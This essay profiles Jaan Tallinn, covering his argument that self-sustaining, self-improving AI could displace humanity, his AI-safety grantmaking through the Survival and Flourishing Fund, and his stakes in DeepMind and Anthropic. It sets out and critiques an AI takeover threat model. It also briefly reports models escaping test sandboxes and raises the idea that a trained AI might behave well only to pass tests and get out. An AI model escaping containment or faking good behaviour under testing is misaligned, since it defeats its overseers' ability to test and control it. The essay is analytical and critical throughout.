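# Jaan Tallinn: a billionaire who funds AI safety, invests in AI companies and wants AI training halted

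## Who Jaan Tallinn is and why he thinks AI could end humanity

Jaan Tallinn, born in 1972, is an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build Skype and has since given much of his time to existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. He thinks artificial intelligence is the largest such risk. He funds research and campaigning on it, but also holds a large stake in Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI models. In a BBC interview in December 2026, he called for a halt to the training of new models, according to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026).

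Tallinn grew up in Soviet Estonia and studied theoretical physics at the University of Tartu. With two schoolmates, Ahti Heinla and Priit Kasesalu, he founded the games company Bluemoon, whose *Kosmonaut* (1989) was the first Estonian game to sell abroad and earned $5,000. By 1999 Bluemoon faced bankruptcy, and the founders took remote programming jobs at the Swedish company Tele2. Tallinn then developed Kazaa, a program that let people copy files directly from one another's computers, for two former Tele2 employees, Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis. Around 2003 the team reused this peer-to-peer technology for Skype, which carried phone calls over the internet. eBay bought Skype in 2005 for $2.5 billion, and Tallinn sold his shares.

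### Yudkowsky's essays

Tallinn was still working at Skype, and looking for something to do next, when he came across "Staring into the Singularity", an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. It predicted that human civilisation would end within thirty years, with the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky was a self-taught theorist at a small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and had written more than a thousand other pieces. In Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, a podcast interview with the physicist Steve Hsu from late April 2026, Tallinn described the software he wrote to get through them. It put the essays in chronological order, annotated the cryptic links, and cut off each comment thread after Yudkowsky's last reply.

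The reading took most of a year, according to *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a winter 2018 profile in Popular Science. Tallinn then emailed Yudkowsky, and in 2009 the two met at a Panera Bread in Millbrae, California, and talked for four hours. In *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an April 2023 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Tallinn recalled that he had looked for flaws in the arguments and found none.

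Tallinn had been persuaded mainly by two ideas. The first was that the human brain has been the main force shaping the future, and that this era may be ending. Humans decide what happens to the planet, and chimpanzees don't, because humans are more intelligent, but humans are now working hard to build AI that would end that advantage. The second was recursive self-improvement, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. People use AI to build more capable AI, then use that to build the next, and progress speeds up. Tallinn has said that he treats an argument as he would a program. He looks for a bug, and if he can't find one, he gives the conclusion some probability. This is a good way to test whether an argument is consistent but a poor way to test its premises, and in 2009 there was very little evidence for or against them.

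The dates suggest that Tallinn's fears began before his early investment in the London company DeepMind, although Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, writes that the investment first set them off. Tallinn says he has known DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis since about 2011, two years after the meeting in Millbrae. GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, published an exchange in which he credited Yudkowsky's institute with first bringing the problem to his attention.

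Yudkowsky's readers grew into the rationalists, a community centred on his essays and the website LessWrong and known for its early concern about AI. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. Some effective altruists are also longtermists, who believe that the effects of our actions on the far future are a leading moral priority.

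Tallinn keeps a little distance from the labels "rationalist", "effective altruist" and "longtermist". On Manifold he called himself a supporter of the group that revived LessWrong and now runs Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. At an effective altruism conference in 2018 he listed the movement's growth among the things that had gone well, and said money probably had the most effect when given to its organisations and other nonprofits. He didn't apply any of the three labels to himself on either occasion. When Hsu used the word "doomer", he objected and suggested "anti-extinctionist" instead.

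### The argument

Tallinn fears a future in which AI no longer needs people. He calls such AI self-sustaining, meaning it can build and maintain its own infrastructure and improve itself without human help.

Tallinn told Hsu that the leading AI companies are in a cutthroat race. Until recently, each had to release its best model as fast as it could to bring in revenue and investment. If one company slowed down alone, it would only drop out while the others carried on. Tallinn said Hassabis once planned to build up a comfortable lead and then use it to work on safety. That stopped working when OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic and xAI, because people and ideas move between the companies and keep any one of them from getting far ahead. In this kind of race, managers want AI to do as much of the work of developing AI as it can.

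Recursive self-improvement begins in a mundane form, with coding agents writing the software for training the next generation of models and chip designers using AI to design the next generation of chips. Tallinn compares the result to an epidemic, in which more viruses cause more infections and growth is exponential. For now the loop runs through factories and offices, but he thinks it could tighten until a system inside one data centre improves itself directly. For people who find that hard to picture, he suggests imagining an AI company that replaces its staff with AI one job after another, and eventually its chief executive, so that development continues as before with no humans working there.

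To those who say we can always pull the plug on AI, Tallinn replies that we sort of pulled the plug on COVID, and it is still around. He argues that people can switch AI off today only because it cannot yet develop and maintain its own infrastructure, and that competition pushes companies to remove that limit. Self-improvement alone would not stop people from switching AI off, because a coding agent that builds a better successor still depends on them for electricity and spare parts.

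Then AI's needs crowd out ours. Robots build the data centres and later guard them, replacing the police and armies that enforced human laws. Farms lose land to data centres because an AI has no use for food or health care. As more people lose their jobs, businesses have less reason to serve them. All this could happen without any human or machine wanting people dead. In 2018 Tallinn made the same point about the climate. He said a change of a hundred degrees is tiny on an astronomical scale and machines would have no reason to prevent it, but it would make us extinct in minutes.

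Tallinn hedges these claims more than his critics tend to notice. He opened the interview by saying that nobody knows how the future will unfold. When Hsu asked for a detailed story of an AI escaping, Tallinn declined, saying that each added detail makes a scenario less likely. He called the economic takeover "probably not very likely" because it has too many steps, and said its merit is that it's easy to understand. Five independent steps that are each 80% likely have only a 33% chance of all happening. His general claim is more likely to be true than any one story, since AI might become self-sustaining by some route outside the economy, as COVID did. But it is also harder to check, which is a reason to look at the steps one at a time.

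### Three weak steps

In 2018 an elderly guest at a Cambridge college dinner told Tallinn that an AI would need a body to take over. Tallinn replied that he could do a lot of damage from a basement with an internet connection, Popular Science reported. No doubt he could, but it is much harder for an AI to sustain itself than to do damage. An AI that brought down the power grid would cut off its own electricity. To outlast us, it would need mines, chip factories and power stations that run without people. Tallinn himself has given some evidence that this is a long way off. He told Hsu that the war in Iran had set back data centres planned for the Middle East, and that disrupted energy flows were apparently also delaying chip manufacturing.

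The roboticist Rodney Brooks concludes from this gradualness that we will have belligerent machines well before any that could threaten humanity, and merely annoying ones before that. Schneier (2023), in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, quotes him with approval and expects to see new security risks coming long before they arrive. Tallinn partly agrees. In explaining why he still has hope, he said the first dangerous system may act even though it can barely sustain itself. But he doubts whether anyone would heed the warning. Existing models have already escaped sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test them, and he described the world outside the United States and China as asleep at the wheel. I think the physical objection is a serious problem for his timetable of "years, not decades", and a smaller one for his conclusion.

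The farmland step has a different difficulty. Data centres need money to outbid farms, and that money currently comes from investors and customers, who need food. The standard reason to expect people to keep a place in such an economy is the principle of comparative advantage, from the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. It holds that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. Tallinn replies that we don't trade with ants or rabbits, and that grass grows without any economy. His reply is strong if the AI is fully self-sustaining, because Ricardo's result assumes that neither side can take what the other has, and it doesn't guarantee a wage that buys enough food.

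The reply is much weaker for the years before that point, when companies would still be selling to people and governments would still be taxing, zoning land and enforcing contracts. Tallinn is unsure about this period. On The Cognitive Revolution he admitted to "a lot of confusion about how economy works", given that some jobs exist mainly to make a boss feel important and AI would be no good at those. The farms would lose only if nobody acted to protect them, and Tallinn himself offers counterexamples. No human cloning industry exists, though one might have been profitable, and deliberate effort limited the spread of nuclear weapons.

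The argument could fail even if every other step holds, because people might succeed at alignment, the attempt to make an AI's goals match human ones. An AI that wanted people to flourish would leave the farms alone however powerful it became. In 2023 Tallinn summarised the case for optimism made by Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders. By his account, they argue that some abilities emerge only in frontier models, the most capable of their time, so researchers need to train such models to learn how to align them. They also argue that models become easier to interact with as they grow more competent.

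Tallinn said that this made a lot of sense, but he worried about how many times anyone could do it safely, since pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw data, is largely uncontrolled. He also raised a problem that more attempts would not fix. Training selects a system for how it behaves, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour, including wanting to pass the test in order to get out. Both the optimist and Tallinn would therefore predict good behaviour under testing, so seeing it does little to settle their disagreement.

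### The 1% remark

In the same 2023 interview, Tallinn estimated the chance of a "life ending disaster" at between 1% and 50% for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training, and took the geometric mean, about 7%. After five or six more such increases, he said, we would be more likely dead than not. That doesn't follow from a steady 7% risk, which would add up to about 35% after six increases and pass 50% only at the tenth. Our survival since then doesn't refute his estimate either, because at 7% per increase, we would get through four in a row about three times in four. But his range is so wide that the estimate shows little beyond how worried he was.

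In his best-known statement on the subject, also from 2023, he said he had not met anyone in AI labs who put the risk of "blowing up the planet" below 1%. Barten and Meindertsma, two campaigners for a pause in AI development, quoted him in TIME that July. It is not entirely clear which risk he meant, because the words that identify it are an editor's insertion. They refer to training a next-generation model in TIME, but to a large-scale AI experiment on a campaign page, *AI moratorium is necessary to avoid extinction*.

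This is hearsay, one man's report of what an unknown number of unnamed people believe. People who discuss extinction with a well-known funder of AI safety are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues. Tallinn also knew of at least one prominent exception, since in April 2023 he named Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as someone who dismissed the risks completely. The people he was reporting on were describing their own product, but admitting that it is dangerous is not necessarily against their interests. Tallinn told Hsu that company leaders who acknowledge the danger find it easier to recruit, because talented staff take it seriously, though he believes that many of these leaders are sincere.

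Other evidence supports a looser version of the claim. Fortune (2023) cited a 2022 survey in which about half of the AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. Those estimates were for AI in general, so they can't be compared with a figure for a single model. *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of quotations compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, records OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman answering "Yes" in October 2025 when asked whether superintelligence was still the greatest threat to mankind's existence. There is good evidence of serious worry inside the labs, but not that everyone there put the next model's risk at 1% or more.

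### Whether the argument needs longtermism

It doesn't, at anything like the odds Tallinn gives. A 7% chance of killing everyone now alive, some eight billion people, amounts to 560 million expected deaths, and no one has to count a single future person to find that intolerable. His own stated worry is similarly close to home. Asked on Manifold whether existential risk was his main concern, he answered that people "will not live very long now". (The transcript prints the line under the interviewer's name, but it is evidently his reply.)

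Longtermism makes a difference when the risk is small or when delay does harm. If AI would cure diseases, a pause would mean that some people who are ill today die. Somebody who counts only the living might accept a modest risk of catastrophe to save them, while somebody who also counts future generations would wait longer. Tallinn sometimes takes the long view. In 2023 he said that if we survive, life in the universe could be unfathomably better than it is now. On the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, he said that humanity, seen at astronomical scales, is only just intelligent enough to build superintelligence.

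But Tallinn disagrees with people who use the long view to justify welcoming machines as our successors. One well-known AI researcher told him not to worry, because humans are a disposable species. Tallinn argues that even a grand future has to be good by human standards, and says that growing up in the Soviet Union left him sceptical of lofty abstractions.

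## The institutions and grants he pays for

Tallinn says he first funded small research groups, then tried to bring the study of existential risk into universities, then turned to lawmakers and finally to public opinion. His emphasis has shifted, but he still pays for all four kinds of work.

### From research groups to public opinion

Tallinn had few people to fund at first. When a LessWrong reader asked why a European gave so much of his money away in the United States, Tallinn (2025) answered in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that when he took up AI safety, nearly everyone who knew anything about it lived in the Bay Area, with a few more in Oxford. Fortune (2020) reported that he gave to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and to the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded at Oxford. He was still supporting MIRI in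 2025, when he offered it $1.6 million, most of it on condition that other people gave too. The Oxford institute closed in 2024, but the following year Tallinn gave $80,000 to Bostrom's new organisation, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

In 2012 Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. His first gift of about $200,000 was enough to pay a few researchers for a year or so, and his co-founders' reputations probably mattered more than the money. Rees was Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, so the centre gave academic standing to a worry that most people had met only in online essays. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* (2018), Tallinn said that probably the most important change in his eight years in the field was that people could talk about AI safety in public without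 being ostracised. The centre deserves some of the credit, as do Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the progress of AI.

In 2014 Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, best known for its open letters on AI, with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. He was an early donor, but other people have given it far more. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it a holding of Shiba Inu, a joke currency, with a paper value of about $665 million. Tallinn's gifts to all recipients that year came to $22 million. The published list of his 2025 grants does not include the institute, which now makes large grants of its own.

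That 2025 list shows the later stages clearly. The largest grant, $2.0 million, went to the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might escape human control. A commenter under Tallinn's 2024 overview credited him with much of what got the project started. The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and presses for regulation, received $1.6 million, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism received $783,000. University laboratories received much less, with $170,000 going to a group at Cornell and $101,000 to one at Toronto.

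### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund works

Tallinn made the 2025 grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has organised a large part of his giving since 2019. It is run by a small board that includes the researcher Andrew Critch. The charitable money is mainly in a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends gifts to charities. A sister company handles grants to businesses.

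Tallinn supplies the money, states his priorities, helps choose the assessors and decides how far to defer to each. The assessors judge the applicants, but according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), he could adjust the final amounts and remains free to fund applicants that the process as a whole did not endorse.

The fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process", and calls its assessors recommenders. For each applicant, a recommender states how much value each additional sum would have. The software does not let these values rise as the total grows, because the first $100,000 may keep a small group running, while the tenth may only pay for a nicer office. The recommenders read one another's notes, discuss their biggest disagreements and revise their numbers. Tallinn similarly states how much he values letting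 each recommender direct an additional sum.

The software then hands out the money in small amounts. Each amount goes to the recommender Tallinn values most at that point, and that recommender's numbers determine which applicant gets it. Every grant to an applicant, whichever recommender made it, lowers the value of the next grant to that applicant.

Suppose that recommenders A and B each direct $200,000 in steps of $100,000, and that two groups, X and Y, have applied. The recommenders have entered these values:

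| | First step to X | Second step to X | First step to Y | Second step to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender A | 10 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Recommender B | 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |

Suppose also that, under Tallinn's numbers, A and B take turns, with A first. (The process doesn't require this. If he trusted A much more, A could spend everything before B spent anything.) A funds X, at a value of 10, and then B funds Y, at 9. Y now has its first $100,000, so the next step to Y would be worth 3 to A, down from 7. A therefore funds X again, at 4. B spends the last step on Y, at 5, and each group ends up with $200,000.

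If the two had worked separately, A would have split the money between X and Y, while B would have given everything to Y. Y would have received $300,000 and X only $100,000. The process lets A see that B has already covered Y's most urgent needs. It also means that a recommender who gives nothing to a group may still think well of it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its process so that an applicant can succeed with one enthusiastic supporter even if everyone else is doubtful, and it warns that the results don't represent the recommenders' average opinion. In 2025, three recommenders on a "Freedom Track", which looks for ways to prevent concentrations of authority, directed $1,002,000 to a research group called Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. Six on the Main Track directed $12,000 to it. The design is a good way to find unusual projects that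 a committee would reject, but it also makes it easier for a project to get funded because of one person's mistake.

In the same round, the fund expected the Freedom Track's recommenders to direct $2 million to $4 million, but they directed $14 million, or 41% of the total. Three others on a "Fairness Track", concerned with using AI to help disempowered people, had the same expected budget and directed $1.8 million. Tallinn sets how much he values deferring to each recommender, so the gap presumably depends largely on whom he chose to trust.

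### Faster grants and matching pledges

A round takes six to eight months, which is too slow for a group about to miss its payroll. So Tallinn also funds speculation grants, which people called speculators can approve in as little as a week. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was one of the first to join, in early 2022. He wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charities as he saw fit. By February 2025 the program had about 40 speculators with a combined budget of about $20 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*.

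These grants also work as a filter, because an applicant normally needs one to enter a round. The fund later subtracts the grant from the amount recommended in the round. If that amount is smaller than the grant, the applicant keeps the full grant. In 2025 the Secure AI Project, which works on AI legislation, had a speculation grant of $520,000 and a final recommendation of $383,000, so it kept the $520,000.

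Speculators gain or lose influence according to how the next round's recommenders rate their choices. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives the example of a speculator who has $200,000 and grants $50,000 of it. The recommenders later judge that the grant was worth as much as $33,000 of the best money in the round. If Tallinn has chosen to pay back three times that value, the speculator's remaining $150,000 grows by $99,000, to $249,000. This rewards good early grants if the recommenders recognize them, but a speculator will lose budget for a good grant whose value they all miss.

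Matching pledges, which began in 2025, pay out only if a group raises money elsewhere. They made up about $9.7 million of that year's recommendations. Each applicant chooses how much of Tallinn's money it gets for every outside dollar, from 25 cents to $4. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose the lowest rate for a pledge of $696,000, so it had to raise almost $2.8 million to collect it all. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose $3, so it had to raise $90,000 to collect $270,000. Choosing a low rate can help an applicant, because the S-process counts the outside money in its favour. Tallinn, apparently referring to these pledges, called them an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, since the fund's money was getting "ridiculously contested".

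### How much he gives

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced about $146 million in connection with its rounds since 2019. The figures below come from adding the rounds in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the total for 2025. Some early rounds had donors besides Tallinn, and the 2023 figure includes $9.6 million that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised for him.

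| Year of the round | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2019 (last quarter) | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $34.9 million |

The 2024 figure includes $4.1 million for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, secure components that could enforce agreed limits on how AI chips are used. Governments could use them to check that nobody was secretly training a forbidden model.

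Tallinn also gives outside these rounds. In 2020 he publicly pledged that in each of the next five years he would give at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, Ethereum's currency (Tallinn, 2020, *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*). In 2021 the lowest price was $718.11, which made the minimum $14.4 million, and he gave $22 million (Tallinn, 2022, *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*). In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, which made the minimum $42 million. He gave $51 million and spent another $2 million on administration and software.

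The formula made his giving rise with the cryptocurrency market, but because it used the year's lowest price, he could have met the pledge by selling 20,000 ether on any day of that year. A fixed sum in dollars would have given charities more certainty, but much less money if he had set it at 2020 prices. The pledge ran through 2024. When a reader asked whether he had a plan for giving the rest away before AI made money useless, Tallinn said he had none. He was unsure how much time was left, and said that even if he knew it was two years, it wasn't obvious what to buy.

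For 2025 he promised the fund's round at least $10 million, and it recommended $34.3 million. About 86% went to AI and 7% to biosecurity, by the count in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The rest went to causes as varied as fertility, longevity and mathematics. Eight of the grants were above $1 million, and together they made up about a third of the money:

| Recipient | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|
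| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1,607,000 |
| SecureDNA (screens orders for synthetic DNA) | $1,500,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure (runs LessWrong and Lighthaven) | $1,311,000 |
| Palisade Research (tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour) | $1,133,000 |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $1,022,000 |
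| Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems | $1,014,000 |

For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated total grants of $20 million to $40 million, with the main results due in September and the rest at the end of November. Every round since late 2022 had ended above the top of its estimate. The fund also added three themed rounds of $2 million to $4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The self-enhancement round is closest to Tallinn's fears about AI, as its organisers argue that people who become more intelligent might keep pace with AI, both economically and ecologically. The organisers of the animal welfare round think that how people treat animals now may shape how AI systems later treat all sentient life.

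Tallinn has estimated that the world spends about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and less than $1 billion on AI safety. At that rate, infrastructure spending equals his entire 2025 grant round about every 18 minutes. But the round is at least 3% of his figure for safety, a large share for one person. Comparing the two totals exaggerates how outmatched safety work is, because most of the trillion buys buildings and machines, while safety groups mainly need salaries. A few million dollars, a tiny fraction of a data centre's budget, can double the size of a small research field.

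### The objection to one donor

The same arithmetic worries people who think a few donors have too much power over AI safety. One admirer told Tallinn that he had funded a huge share of the worthwhile attempts to avert doom, perhaps most of them. If that is even roughly right, researchers have a strong reason to care what he and his advisers think. Agreement among safety groups that passed the same funder's selection is also weaker evidence for their conclusions than agreement reached independently, even if all the groups are sincere.

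Lobbying makes this more serious because it affects people who never asked for Tallinn's help. In its 2025 round, the fund recommended about $3.3 million for four groups that campaign on AI policy: the AI Policy Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Legislators who hear from all four may think they represent four separate constituencies. But AI companies also lobby, with far more money, and the fund publishes the name and amount of each grant, so anyone can check who paid.

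Tallinn's best defence is that he delegates. Twelve recommenders assessed the applicants in 2025, and some of them work on present harms of AI, such as unfair treatment, more than on extinction. But many of the others come from the circles he was already funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names the blogger Scott Alexander and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the effective altruist careers charity 80,000 Hours. Three of the six people it names served again in 2025. Five of the nine named recommenders in 2025 are also on the public list of speculators, as is Yudkowsky. Delegating this way protects the field from Tallinn's whims much better than from errors the whole community shares.

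It also creates conflicts of interest. Two of the 2025 Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. The Main Track directed only $46,000 to MIRI, and the other $1,561,000 came from the Freedom Track, where neither of them sat. So there is no sign that they voted themselves the money, but their fellow recommenders were still judging their colleagues' organisation.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone and helped build the S-process, has a different complaint. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he told Austin Chen that the fund's managers had become risk-averse and opinionated about which grants they would allow. He described a rule that permanently barred anyone who did anything remotely like advocating violence, even telling a joke in which a fictional character advocated it. He thought the rule would make people afraid to speak freely. Lightcone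 depends heavily on this money, so Habryka has a stake in looser rules, but he also took a risk by criticising the fund in public. A rule like this would matter less if applicants had many other funders.

AI safety groups have at least one larger funder than Tallinn. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $36 million to one safety group, Redwood Research, which is more than Tallinn's entire 2025 round. But Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of such money depended on AI companies going public. Donors enriched by those IPOs would make the field less dependent on Tallinn, but would leave it dependent on the fortunes of the companies it studies. Matching pledges address the reliance on Tallinn more directly, although a group can satisfy one by finding a single rich supporter from the same community.

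Critics have also attacked a 2022 grant of just under half a million dollars to the foundation of Simone and Malcolm Collins, an American couple who campaign for people to have more children. The couple also promote screening embryos for genetic traits such as intelligence, which critics regard as a new form of eugenics. The Collinses reply that falling birth rates endanger civilisation and that they oppose any coercion. The grant is hard to reconcile with Tallinn's own priorities, because a shrinking population could do lasting damage over generations, while he expects AI to become dangerous within years.

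When people complain about odd grants, the fund generally answers that one recommender's enthusiasm is enough and that the others can record their dissent. In 2025 at least two recommenders publicly disowned a recommendation of $667,000 to the fertility company Ovelle Bio, but it still went on the list. The decision is still Tallinn's, because he chooses whom to trust and can refuse to pay.

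## His investments in DeepMind and Anthropic

Tallinn also bought shares in companies whose work he feared. He hoped to have a voice inside them and steer them towards safety. Even if nobody listened, he wanted his investment to "displace money that doesn't care", as he put it in April 2023 in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. Because a start-up sells a limited number of shares in a funding round, the ones he bought weren't available to investors who cared only about profit. By then he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups.

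### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis and two partners founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Tallinn sat on its board and was an early investor, as were Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. Google bought the company in 2014, so his formal influence there lasted at most four years. Hassabis stayed in charge, but Tallinn said on Manifold that he was pretty sure much of Hassabis's effort now goes into navigating Google's internal politics.

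One problem for an investor with Tallinn's aims is that any lab that does well soon needs more money than its first backers can supply, and whoever provides that money gains influence over the lab.

### Anthropic's first large round

Tallinn met Dario Amodei through Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. While Amodei was at OpenAI, Tallinn saw him and his colleagues regularly and offered to support the company's safety research, but ultimately put no money in. Amodei then left with several colleagues to start Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety.

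Accounts differ on whether Tallinn or Amodei made contact first. Semafor reported that Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard Amodei was leaving. According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), which summarises a profile in the American Forbes, Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others.

On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in its Series A, a start-up's first large funding round, with Tallinn as the lead investor. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also invested. The company promised to make large models easier to interpret and steer, and expected to focus on research at first. But Amodei also said in the announcement that Anthropic would build its own "more capable, general, and reliable AI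 systems" and then deploy them.

Tallinn told Semafor that he thought it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but also that "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed everyone up. The word usually refers to nuclear weapons, where one more country with the bomb adds to the danger even if its government is careful. His own account of the AI race supports the comparison, because he names Anthropic among the companies that ended Hassabis's plan to use a lead to work on safety. OpenAI had already largely undermined that plan by 2021, but a third strong lab made such a lead even harder to recover.

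He chose not to join Anthropic's board. He said on Manifold that it would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work with the Future of Life Institute. A director owes a duty to the company, which would be awkward to combine with campaigning for limits on what it does. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, as "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Muehlhauser served on the board until 2024.

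Tallinn himself declined a voting seat on Anthropic's board. He became an observer instead, which let him attend meetings without a vote and remain free to criticise the company. Hsu described the position as permanent, and Tallinn didn't correct him. By 2026 the only investor with a seat on the board was Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark, according to Forbes. She had led a $450 million funding round in May 2023 that valued Anthropic at $5 billion.

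### What became of his voice

By April 2023 Tallinn thought the strategy had failed. The Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months, and Anthropic and the other labs he had funded did not sign it. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor, complaining that people who were privately worried were publicly avoiding any step to address the problem. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, answered that the company's policy was not to sign petitions.

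A missing signature is a poor measure of influence, because a company can refuse to sign a letter and still act on some of its advice. Tallinn credited Anthropic with doing this. He called it the most safety-conscious of the leading labs, and said it could have released its chatbot Claude much earlier but had waited to deal with safety concerns. His disappointment went beyond the letter, because he had come to believe that even conscientious companies could no longer keep AI under control. He said of the work at Anthropic, "I'm not sure if anyone should be" doing it, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models.

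Three years later he had even less say. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Hsu asked Tallinn whether he had played a part in this. "Not directly," he answered. He said that the board had grown and each stakeholder had less and less voice. He also said that events were moving so fast that it was hard to follow them without being in town, and he lives in Estonia. He added that he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

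He still praised the decision warmly. He had believed that competition would stop any company from holding back its best model, and he called this the first serious counterexample. He hoped it would also ease the pressure on Anthropic's rivals. But the restraint was brief. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use.

Other investors have complained that Amodei doesn't listen to them either. The Information reported in the summer of 2026 that a director had suggested a publicity campaign about the benefits of AI, such as new drugs, and that Amodei rejected it on the spot because he thought AI raised more existential questions. A translation appeared in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). Some investors said that he ignored even experienced technology executives on serious threats to the company, including its conflict with the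 Pentagon. The complaints are anonymous and mostly concern commercial and political advice. Someone with Tallinn's fears might even find them reassuring, because investors would also find it hard to make such a chief executive move faster.

The best evidence that an investor had changed a lab's conduct would be a costly decision that its managers had been about to make the other way, along with a record, such as board minutes or a director's testimony, that the investor had pressed for it beforehand. No such evidence about Tallinn is public. The late release of Claude was costly, but he didn't claim to have asked for it, and he has disclaimed any direct part in the Mythos decision. The clearest trace of his influence is Muehlhauser's place on the board, though that concerns who made the decisions rather than what they decided.

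This is weak evidence that he had no effect, because private advice seldom leaves a record. Tallinn declined to tell Semafor what he and Amodei had discussed before the investment. Even with better records, his influence might be hard to identify, because he backed founders who already shared many of his fears. Anthropic might have made the same cautious choices without his advice.

### The listing and his fortune

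Tallinn's influence shrank while his shares became very valuable. In September 2026 the Estonian business daily Äripäev included his Anthropic stake in its rich list for the first time. The list put his fortune at €10.3 billion, far more than anyone else's in the country, according to Деловые ведомости's *В портфеле лидера ТОПа самых богатых есть инвестиции* (2026).

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, put the company's value at the end of that day at about $1.76 trillion, but wrote on 28 November that it had since fallen closer to $1 trillion.

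After the listing, Forbes estimated Tallinn's stake in Anthropic at about $18 billion and his net worth at more than $20 billion. *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (Деловые ведомости, 2026) gives a lower Estonian estimate of €15.5 billion for his assets at the time of the listing. All these figures depend on the share price. At the first day's closing value, $18 billion would be about 1% of Anthropic. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the same 1% would be worth $10 billion.

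Tallinn has said little about what he will do with the money. His giving pledge ended in 2024, and by his own account he had no plan for the rest. He gave $51 million in 2024, and at that rate he would need about 350 years to give away an $18 billion stake. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic was still private in 2024 and shares in a private company are hard to sell. But he expects AI to become self-sustaining within years, not decades, so by his own forecast he has little time to spend the money on preventing that.

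### Whether the investment reduced the risk

Tallinn's reason for investing in Anthropic, that he took the place of a less careful investor, assumes that other people would have financed the company anyway. His own worry about proliferation assumes that nobody else would have, in which case he displaced no one and helped to start another company at the frontier.

Anthropic would probably have found the money without Tallinn, since Schmidt and others were willing to invest in 2021 and Google had put in $300 million by April 2023. But the money might have come later or on worse terms. Many of the company's first employees came from the AI safety community, and some of them may have found it easier to join a company that Tallinn backed.

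In any case, the displacement didn't last, because Tallinn could keep other people's money out of only part of one round. Anthropic later sold shares to Google, Spark and many others. Its listing alone raised more than $80 billion, and the whole Series A was about 0.15% of that.

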